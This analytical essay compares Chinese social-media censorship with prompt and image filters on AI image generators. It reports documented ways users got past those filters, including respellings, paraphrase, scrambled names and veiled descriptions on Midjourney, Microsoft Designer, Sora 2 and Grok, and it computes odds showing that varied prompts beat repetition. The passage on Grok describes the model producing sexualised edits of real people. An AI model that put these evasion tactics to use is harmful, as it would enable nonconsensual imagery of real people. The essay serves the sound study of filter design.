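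Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, measured how quickly Weibo removed posts. They picked about 3,500 users whose posts had been removed before and checked their pages once a minute for seven weeks in 2012. They focused on deleted posts that returned a "permission denied" error, which users apparently cannot cause by deleting their own posts. Almost 30% of these deletions came within half an hour of posting and about 90% within a day. A few came more than a month later.

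How quickly Weibo deleted posts varied a lot by topic. It began heavily deleting posts about the death toll from a Beijing rainstorm within 50 minutes of the first post, but took 22 days to do the same for a story about "corpse plants" in Dalian. Weibo responded fastest to subjects that were also popular among ordinary users.

Posts also disappeared sooner if their author had had many deleted before. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may watch such users more closely, but they acknowledge that something else these users share, such as a habit of using the same keywords, might explain the faster deletions.

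The researchers think software did most of the filtering, while a smaller staff looked for new spellings and adjusted the lists. Weibo received about 70,000 posts a minute, and they assumed that a fast reviewer could read 50 in that time. Reading everything would take 1,400 people at a time, or 4,200 in three shifts. Weibo held some posts for a person to review before anyone else could see them. A test post containing "falun" took more than five hours to appear, although Weibo had blamed the delay on "server data synchronization" and said it would last a minute or two.

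Weibo can act against accounts as well as posts. During the homophone experiment, it blocked four of the researchers' 12 accounts and froze two more. It asked for a phone number for the frozen accounts, then rejected every number, saying the system was busy. The accounts had sent about 100 posts each on average, half of them disguised, so the experiment can't show whether disguising words makes an account less likely to be blocked or frozen.

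Losing an account was a minor nuisance for the researchers. A writer with 50,000 followers would also lose the audience, and the company would be more likely to report that writer to the authorities. In a 2021 study that Batke and Edelson cite, Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller found that the decision to report a user depends less on what a post says than on who wrote it and how widely it has spread. A well-known writer therefore has good reason to behave like a prisoner in the panopticon, even if most other users do not.

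### Small obstacles

Roberts's explanation for everyone else does not depend on fear. In 2017 testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, she divided Chinese censorship into fear, which threatens punishment; friction, which makes information harder to find or spread; and flooding, which distracts people or dilutes information with other material. Stanford FSI's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes the firewall as a tax on information, made up of small inconveniences.

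In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts says that people can still reach censored information if they really want it, but most don't bother. She thinks this benefits the government, because heavy repression can backfire and can also cut the government off from information about its own population. The government therefore uses fear mainly against journalists and other opinion leaders.

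An experiment on students supports the idea that most people don't bother. Free access to the uncensored internet alone did not lead the students to look for politically sensitive information. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* describes the experiment, which ran from 2015 to 2017. Yuyu Chen and David Yang randomly assigned 1,400 university students in Beijing to either the usual censored internet or free uncensored access. The full study is *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019).

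Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to read the blocked information, and those students kept reading it after the encouragement ended. According to the American Economic Association, they became more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan to leave China. So students could develop an interest in the blocked material, though most didn't look for it on their own. If they had no potential interest in it, the firewall would hardly matter. The students were all at university in Beijing, however, and a person with a specific reason to look might behave very differently.

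The Covid-19 outbreak gave many people such a reason. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, studied what happened after the government locked down Wuhan in January 2020. The number of people posting to Twitter in Chinese from locations in China rose 1.4-fold almost immediately, although the site had been blocked there since 2009. In the province around Wuhan, Twitter activity doubled and was still at that level a month later. Across the country, about 10% more accounts remained active in the longer term, which the researchers estimate would mean about 320,000 new users.

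Many of these people also read about political subjects unrelated to the outbreak. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia rose from 12.8 million a day in December 2019 to 14.7 million a day between mid-February and the end of April, including more views of pages on dissidents and on sensitive events in China's past. Wikipedia's figures do not show which country a reader is in, but on Twitter, blocked news organisations and exiled dissidents also gained followers from mainland China. Readers of the German, Italian, Persian and Russian Wikipedias did not turn to unrelated political subjects in this way during their own countries' outbreaks.

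A new block can have a similar effect. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, argue that when a government suddenly blocks something people already use, they have a reason to learn to get round the block. The tools they use to do so also give them access to material the government blocked long ago. Chang and colleagues give Instagram as the example.

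These studies show that friction is weakest when people care most, which may be when a government most wants it to work, but they do not show that it fails overall. The estimate of 320,000 newcomers assumes that China had 3.2 million Twitter users before the outbreak. Together, the two groups make up about one in 400 people in China. A government that worries about what most of the population knows can tolerate that, at least for a while.

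### Which standard fits an image block

A creator who wants to discourage casual misuse can reasonably copy the friction model. Suppose someone downloads the Intempo file to make travel posters, types "on fire" out of curiosity and gets a teapot. They will probably try once or twice more, then go back to the posters. Wu and colleagues claim only that their method makes unsafe pictures much harder to generate, "although it might still be possible".

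For prompts about fire on Stable Diffusion, 75% of pictures made with an ordinary pseudo-word showed what the prompt asked for, compared with 2% of those made with a protected one. A user would therefore need an average of 1.3 pictures to get the first success with the ordinary pseudo-word and 50 with the protected one. If each picture takes five seconds, that is about seven seconds compared with a little over four minutes. The program can generate the pictures in a batch while the user does something else.

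Four minutes might deter a bored person, but not someone who has already chosen a victim. That person is more like the people in Wuhan who badly wanted news than like the students in Beijing. If they have made such pictures before with an ordinary file and suddenly get teapots, they may also be like Instagram's users. Once they learn a way round the block, they can try it on other protected files.

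Nor does the block create much reason for self-censorship, since nobody else sees the teapot.

The two filters also have to prevent different kinds of harm. One person who reads a banned article at home does little damage to the Chinese state, which worries more about thousands of people acting together. But one convincing sexual picture of a real person can harm that person as soon as someone else sees it, and any viewer can copy it. If the block is meant to prevent this harm, a single evasion defeats it, just as it defeats a firewall in Crandall and colleagues' sense.

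Friction still has some value even then. If 100 people consider making such a picture and 90 give up, there are ten attackers instead of 100, though that is little comfort to anyone those ten target.

### Fifty attempts

A block that stops 98% of pictures sounds close to complete, but a user can make many. If each picture is stopped independently with a probability of 0.98, the chance that all 50 pictures in a batch are stopped is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

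```
chance that all 50 fail        0.98^50      ≈ 0.36
chance of at least one success 1 − 0.98^50  ≈ 0.64
```

The table gives the same calculation for three of the protection success rates that Wu and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion.

| Test | Rate | 10 pictures | 50 pictures | 150 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed words, deception | 98% | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| Listed words, illegal activity | 95% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
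| Misspelling of "prison" that got through most often | 89% | 69% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of a success in 50 pictures below 1%, the block would have to stop about 99.98% of them.

These figures assume that each picture has the same, independent chance of getting through, but some prompts probably get through far more often than others. In the most extreme case, two prompts in every 100 always work and the rest never do, so the filter still blocks 98% of attempts on average. Someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 50 times then has only a 2% chance of success, while someone who tries 50 different prompts once each has about a 64% chance, the same as before. Changing the prompt is therefore a better strategy than repeating it.

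Real users would also learn from each attempt. If "smoke" produces a slightly burnt-looking tower and "fire" produces a teapot, the user will rely more on "smoke" in the next prompt. Later attempts would therefore be more likely to succeed than earlier ones, which the calculation above does not account for.

Other errors could make 64% too high. An image that counts against the block may not show the protected subject clearly. The judges' questions had an asterisk in place of the subject's name, so some judges may have said yes to a burning tower that looked nothing like the Eiffel Tower. Several of Wu and colleagues' attacks restored the fire but not the subject. If only half of the 2% showed a recognisable subject, the chance of at least one useful picture in 50 would fall to about 39%.

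It is also unclear whether the 2% consists of a few convincing fakes or a larger number of doubtful ones. The judges' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.45, so two judges disagreed about roughly 2.2% of the images. That would fit the second case, with about four images in 100 each convincing slightly less than half of the judges and the other 96 convincing nobody. A batch of 50 would then contain about two doubtful images and perhaps none that everyone accepted. A forger can choose the better of the two, and for a rumour or harassment it may be enough to convince half of the people who see it.

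Someone trying to evade a Chinese platform's filter can't retry as freely. Suppose each post has a 2% chance of getting past the censors for good and a 2% chance of getting the user's account closed. However long the user is willing to keep trying, they will lose the account first about half the time. Without that penalty, their chance of eventually succeeding approaches 100%. Trying to get around the block on a protected pseudo-word carries no such penalty, so a user who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed even if the leak rate is very low, unless none of the wordings they try can work.

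### Checking the picture instead of the prompt

A person who makes a fake image at home usually wants somebody else to see it, and often has to upload it to a platform first. The platform can then examine the picture without knowing the prompt, so paraphrasing the prompt gives no protection at this stage. If the user got flames by describing an orange glow in every window, the picture still contains flames, and the more convincing they are, the more easily software should recognise them.

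China's platforms already check pictures as well as words. WeChat's automatic inspection was meant to catch banned images such as the 1989 photograph of a man standing in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square. Zhu and colleagues found that Weibo posts with pictures disappeared sooner than posts without them, though they don't establish why. In their statistical model, a picture shortened an original post's expected life by about a third, after allowing for differences such as how much the author posted.

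Weibo could also remove copies quickly. When it deleted several reposts of the same original, the deletion times had a standard deviation of less than five minutes in more than 82% of cases, which suggests that a moderator found one post and used a tool to remove the rest. A platform could remove copies of a fake photograph in the same way if each carried an identification number linking it to the original, as Weibo's reposts did. A copy that someone saves and uploads again has no such link, so the platform has to compare the pictures to find it.

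This kind of check suits some harms better than others. A platform that bans all nudity can remove a sexual picture without working out whether it is real. A picture of the Intempo building on fire is harder to judge, because a fake might look like a genuine news photograph, which the platform would not want to remove. The platform would need to know whether the building had really burned. A watermark in the pseudo-word could help, but only if the fake came from a watermarked file and the mark survived editing.

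Delay is a problem too. Even on Weibo, with its large staff and its fear of the authorities, about 70% of the deletions that Zhu and colleagues recorded came more than half an hour after the post. With a delay like that, other people may save a picture before it is deleted. A check before publication would avoid this, but it would hold up harmless pictures or block some of them by mistake.

A second check, however, would lower the odds of evasion. Suppose a platform stops 90% of the fakes that get past the pseudo-word's block, and the two checks fail independently. Only 0.2% of the pictures would then pass both, and the chance that at least one of 50 pictures does so would drop from 64% to about 10%. The user would also have to upload the pictures to find out which ones pass, and every rejected upload would give the platform a reason to close the account or look at who owns it.

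The user can avoid all of this by sharing the picture elsewhere. Some sites do little checking, and a messaging service with end-to-end encryption cannot inspect pictures on its servers. Someone who wants to humiliate one person may not need a public platform, since they can email the picture to that person's family or employer.

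## Word lists on hosted image generators

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers faces a mix of the two situations. Only a machine reads the prompt, as with a pseudo-word, but the company sees every attempt and, like Weibo, can change its word list the same day and close accounts.

Unlike a trained trigger, a plain list on such a service can miss a misspelled word that the text encoder still interprets as intended. The list compares characters, and the encoder then interprets whatever gets past it, as a human reader does on Weibo. Encoders that handle misspellings better make this evasion easier.

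### Baidu and the keyword library

In late August 2022, Baidu released a demo of ERNIE-ViLG, an image generator that takes prompts in Chinese. MIT Technology Review tested it for *There’s no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* (2022). The demo rejected the names of Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong and Baidu's founder, as well as the word "revolution" and a slang term for getting round the firewall. It also rejected requests to draw Tiananmen Square.

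"Democracy" and "government" each went through alone, but "democracy Middle East" and "British government" were blocked. This looks like WeChat's blocking of keyword combinations, and it would also have stopped someone from using "British government" in a prompt to illustrate an article about Westminster.

At first the demo told users that it had found sensitive words. By 12 September, the message said only that the content did not meet the rules. Baidu declined to comment, and its only visible response was this change, which made the filter harder to study. Chinese habits of writing blocklists clearly carried over to image generators, but this case provides no evidence about evasion because the magazine tested which words the demo refused and did not report ways around them.

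China has since written such lists into its standards for generative AI. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024. It covers services that generate text, pictures, audio or video, so an image generator needs a keyword library as much as a chatbot does. The library should have at least 10,000 entries:

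- at least 200 for each of eight risks grouped under socialist values, such as subversion and obscenity
- at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination

Under the document, companies should also update their word lists promptly, at least once a week, and suspend service to a user who enters illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day. A national standard based on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

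The quotas for the 17 risks add up to only 2,500 entries, so a company can choose most of the library itself. It could fill many of those entries with homophones, which would help meet the minimum without covering any new subjects. An image generator can use a keyword library to check prompts, but the library can't catch a forbidden scene in a finished picture unless the picture contains writing.

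### Midjourney's banned words

Midjourney, an American service that users reached through the chat app Discord, banned medical and anatomical words to keep out nudity and gore. A reporter for The Intercept asked it for an image of abortion pills in the style of Matisse (*AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion*, 2023). Midjourney refused, named "abortion" as the banned word and warned that users who circumvented the filter could lose their access. It also refused when Julia Rockwell, a data analyst, asked for a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. Other banned words included "condom" and "speculum", but "liver" and "stethoscope" were allowed.

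Users could easily get around the list by rewording prompts. Rockwell changed one banned medical term to its British spelling, and Midjourney produced nudity and injuries. The reporter got another grotesque picture by paraphrasing "abortion". The list blocked requests for medical illustrations but let through prompts that produced the kind of picture it was meant to prevent. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the reporter that locking down prompts gives "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

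Midjourney banned Xi Jinping's name for a different reason. Its founder, David Holz, wrote that political satire was "pretty not-okay" in China and that he cared more about people there being able to use the tool. *Trump, the Pope and Yoda*, Stanley-Becker and Harwell's March 2023 Washington Post article (republished in full by Prasashan), describes how Midjourney refused Xi's given name and one form of his title but drew him when the reporters slightly rearranged the title. Holz said the company had blocked words related to several countries after complaints from local users, and he would not publish the list. But Midjourney's error message showed The Intercept's reporter which word to change. That gives people trying to evade the block more help than they get from WeChat, which shows no message.

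In April 2023, Holz told The Intercept he was testing algorithms that would be smarter and would not rely on banned words. The old approach lasted a good deal longer than that suggests:

- In August 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got dozens of racist and conspiratorial pictures out of Midjourney, according to EMARKETER's *Study*. One trick was to ask for a harmless substance that looks like blood.
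- In March 2024, Midjourney began blocking pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the American election, about a month after Holz had raised the idea. When the Associated Press tried a banned request twice, the second attempt set off an abuse alert, as PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* (2024) reported.
- In November 2025, Midjourney still banned words such as "lingerie". The researcher behind Victoria University of Wellington's *How AI-generated images are reinforcing gender stereotypes* (2025) found that "algotext", wording that people alter to get past automatic filters, still worked.

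Midjourney could at least ban users. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, lost access without explanation after his fake pictures of Trump's arrest went viral. The size of the audience was probably the deciding factor, as with the Chinese users whom companies report to the authorities.

### Famous names at Microsoft

Microsoft's Bing Image Creator refused "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" in September 2023 but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius". According to 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?*, it also accepted Caligula and Nero, whose histories are more violent. Users had earlier reported refusals for an American flag and for geese. Microsoft replied that it might block prompts that seemed harmless and would adjust the filter in response to feedback. Nobody outside the company knows whether a word list caused the refusals, but a rule that blocks a name only when both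 parts appear would fit the Caesar and Aurelius results.

Later that year, Bing briefly blocked the word "Disney". A reporter for 404 Media still got a slightly blurry Disney logo by describing the studio without naming it. A few minutes later, the name worked again and produced perfect logos. An operator can revise its rules very quickly, but this revision lifted the block.

The best-known case began in January 2024, when fake explicit pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media traced them to the forum 4chan and a Telegram group whose members used Designer, another Microsoft generator. Designer refused celebrities' names, but users got round this with altered names and nicknames, and by describing sexual acts without explicit terms. Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* reports that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had made the Swift pictures with Designer,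 but 404 Media's tests showed that the rewording worked on other celebrities.

In a statement on a Friday, quoted in 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, Microsoft said it was investigating and warned that repeated attempts could lead to loss of access. By Monday 29 January it had strengthened its prompt filtering, according to Neowin and SiliconANGLE (2024), and the known wordings no longer worked. 4chan users said they had already found others, and the pictures were still in circulation.

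Six weeks later, Microsoft blocked more terms after one of its engineers, Shane Jones, complained to the company's board and a federal regulator about violent and sexualised output. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reported that the new blocks included "pro choice" and "pro life". These are broad blocks for a filter against violent images, since both terms are ordinary names for political positions. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reported that people could still trick the tool into producing violent images.

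### Protected characters on Sora 2

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and at first allowed copyrighted characters unless their owners objected. It added restrictions in response to complaints in the first two days, according to Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?*. About a week after launch, the app was refusing public-domain characters. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* gives Steamboat Willie and a request for Dracula in Paris as examples.

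People could get around the restrictions by rewording their prompts. In 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem*, a reporter found that Sora 2 refused the titles of a video game and a cartoon, but recreated the game when the reporter scrambled the words of its title and the cartoon when the prompt described its characters. A prompt with a live streamer's scrambled name produced a man with similar hair, glasses and voice who did not look quite like him. This fits the earlier finding that real faces are harder to describe than objects, although the scrambled name probably contributed to the resemblance.

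Users posted their successful prompts on Reddit and treated finding them as a game. The person who told 404 Media about the trick asked to stay anonymous for fear that OpenAI would close their account. A well-known Weibo writer faces similar but stronger pressure.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks on prompts, video frames and audio transcripts, as well as blocklists that OpenAI adjusted after hiring outsiders to attack the system. In OpenAI's own tests, the checks on finished videos stopped 95.1–99.7% of unsafe ones, depending on the category, and wrongly blocked 0.9–5.4% of harmless ones. The categories were nudity, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. None covered copyrighted characters, which OpenAI had allowed at launch. The most likely explanation for the failure is that the video check did not yet cover these characters, though OpenAI did not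 answer 404 Media's questions.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A plan to license more than 200 Disney characters for AI video fell through at the same time. The closure shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model from all users at once, though Axios does not attribute the closure to evasion.

### Real people on Grok

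Grok, the chatbot on X, can edit a photograph that a user supplies. As with a pseudo-word, the user then needs to describe only the scene. A filter that checks wording has difficulty blocking these requests, because the prompt doesn't need to name anyone and can describe clothing in many ways.

X limited Grok's image creation to paying customers on 8 January 2026, after people had used it to undress large numbers of women in pictures. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" (Bloomberg Government, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to a press article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). X has not explained how the block works, so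 it may not have been a word list, but the gap looks very like one that a word list would leave.

Many users did not need to reword anything, because the limits did not cover Grok's own website or app. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 2,000 conversations on 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority involved nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Between 14 and 16 January, nine Reuters reporters uploaded ordinary photographs of themselves and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. These figures are weak evidence of how well paraphrasing evades a filter, because users could reach Grok where the limits did not apply.

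By June, users had replaced direct requests with veiled descriptions, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Canada's privacy commissioner said there was no sign yet that the new limits were working. Press coverage of Grok contains many complaints about harmful pictures getting through and hardly any about harmless ones being blocked, which suggests a loose filter.

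An attempt can now lead to a lawsuit as well as a closed account. In July 2026, xAI, the company behind Grok, sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised pictures of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). Operators face pressure too. Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, then lifted their blocks after X announced its limits, according to a Reuters report on LexisNexis. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's safeguards, and the allegations remain unresolved, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). A Western operator can therefore have some of the same incentives as a Chinese platform, although regulators have so far complained about missing safeguards, not individual words.

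### Comparing meanings

An obvious improvement is to compare the meaning of a prompt with the meaning of each listed word. In *Latent Guard* (2024), Runtao Liu, Ashkan Khakzar and colleagues describe a filter that does this with the image generator's own text encoder. They add a small trained network on top of the encoder and leave the image model alone. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
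for concept in blocklist:
    p = summarise(prompt, with attention to concept)
    c = summarise(concept)
    if cosine_similarity(p, c) > threshold:
        refuse(prompt)
```

The added network learns to pick out the part of the prompt that bears on the concept. Plain cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors would not be enough, because one harmful word in a long prompt changes the overall vector only a little. The network is trained on harmful prompts that a language model wrote, along with harmless versions of them. Training pulls each harmful prompt towards its concept and pushes the harmless version away.

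The researchers tested prompts that named a concept, prompts that used a synonym, and prompts in which a program had replaced the word with a disguised string that the encoder processes in much the same way. A plain word list did well when the prompt named the concept. On synonyms and disguised strings, it was right about half the time or slightly more, which is close to guessing on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Latent Guard was right about 87% of the time when the prompt named the concept and 82–83% of the time on synonyms and disguised strings.

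The filter did nearly as well on concepts that were not in its training data. An operator can therefore add a concept to the list without retraining the filter, and so keeps the main advantage that Chinese platforms have over people who invent pseudo-words.

At 83% accuracy, the filter would refuse about one in six of the harmless prompts if its mistakes fell equally on harmful and harmless ones. These harmless prompts were deliberately close to harmful ones, so ordinary prompts should be refused less often. The synonym test used only other names for a concept. Describing the concept by its visible parts, which often defeated concept erasure, would be a harder test.

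### Checking the prompt and the picture

OpenAI's 2026 image generator combines several of these defences. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes classifiers that read the request before it reaches the image model. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. In "thinking" mode, a language model plans the picture first. OpenAI trains this model to turn a harmful request into a safe one instead of carrying it out or refusing.

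OpenAI tested this system with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. An AI grader judged each picture ten times and took the consensus as its verdict. The table shows what each check would have caught on its own.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
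| Caught by the picture check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The prompt check alone would have missed 156 forbidden pictures in standard mode. With the picture check added, the number fell to 27, a cut of 83%. The two checks also make fairly separate mistakes:

```
missed by the prompt check     156 / 685        = 22.8%
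missed by the picture check     87 / 685        = 12.7%
both, if independent           22.8% × 12.7%    =  2.9%
both, as measured               27 / 685        =  3.9%
```

The last figure is much nearer to the one for independent checks than to 12.7%, which is roughly what it would be if the same wording fooled both checks.

In thinking mode, the prompt check caught fewer than half of the forbidden pictures. The rewriting had probably already dealt with the obvious requests, leaving those whose wording gave little sign of a forbidden picture. But thinking mode also produced far fewer forbidden pictures, and in both modes the ones that got through made up slightly under 1% of all pictures generated.

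These are OpenAI's own tests, and the AI grader may miss the same things as the AI that does the checking. OpenAI also does not report how often the Images 2.0 checks block harmless pictures, so the improvement's effect on honest users is unclear.

### What the extra checks changed

Paraphrase got past the filters at Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI, much as the Chinese record would suggest. Plain misspelling also worked, though it had disabled only a few of the trained triggers. Most of this evidence comes from journalists, who tend to write about the attempts that work, and none of them measured how often rewording fails. Several of the services never said whether they used a word list or a classifier. The evidence shows that successful rewordings were easy to find, but not that rewording usually worked.

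Revising the word list quickly had limited effect. Microsoft dealt with the known wordings within days, but only after a press report about pictures that had already spread, and users soon said they had found new wordings. Updating a keyword library weekly would leave much the same gap.

The picture check made a larger difference because it does not depend on predicting how users will word their prompts. In standard mode, with prompts like those in OpenAI's test, a forbidden picture would reach the user in 5.0% of attempts with only the prompt check and 0.87% with both checks. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one forbidden picture reaching the user would be about 92% with only the prompt check and about 35% with both.

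That is still a high chance for someone who wants to harm one particular person. But 50 requests of this kind on a hosted service leave a record under the user's account, and OpenAI says it suspends accounts in some cases of continuing misuse. Sora 2 shows that a picture check also has to be designed to detect the relevant content, and Grok shows that the check has to cover every way of accessing the model.
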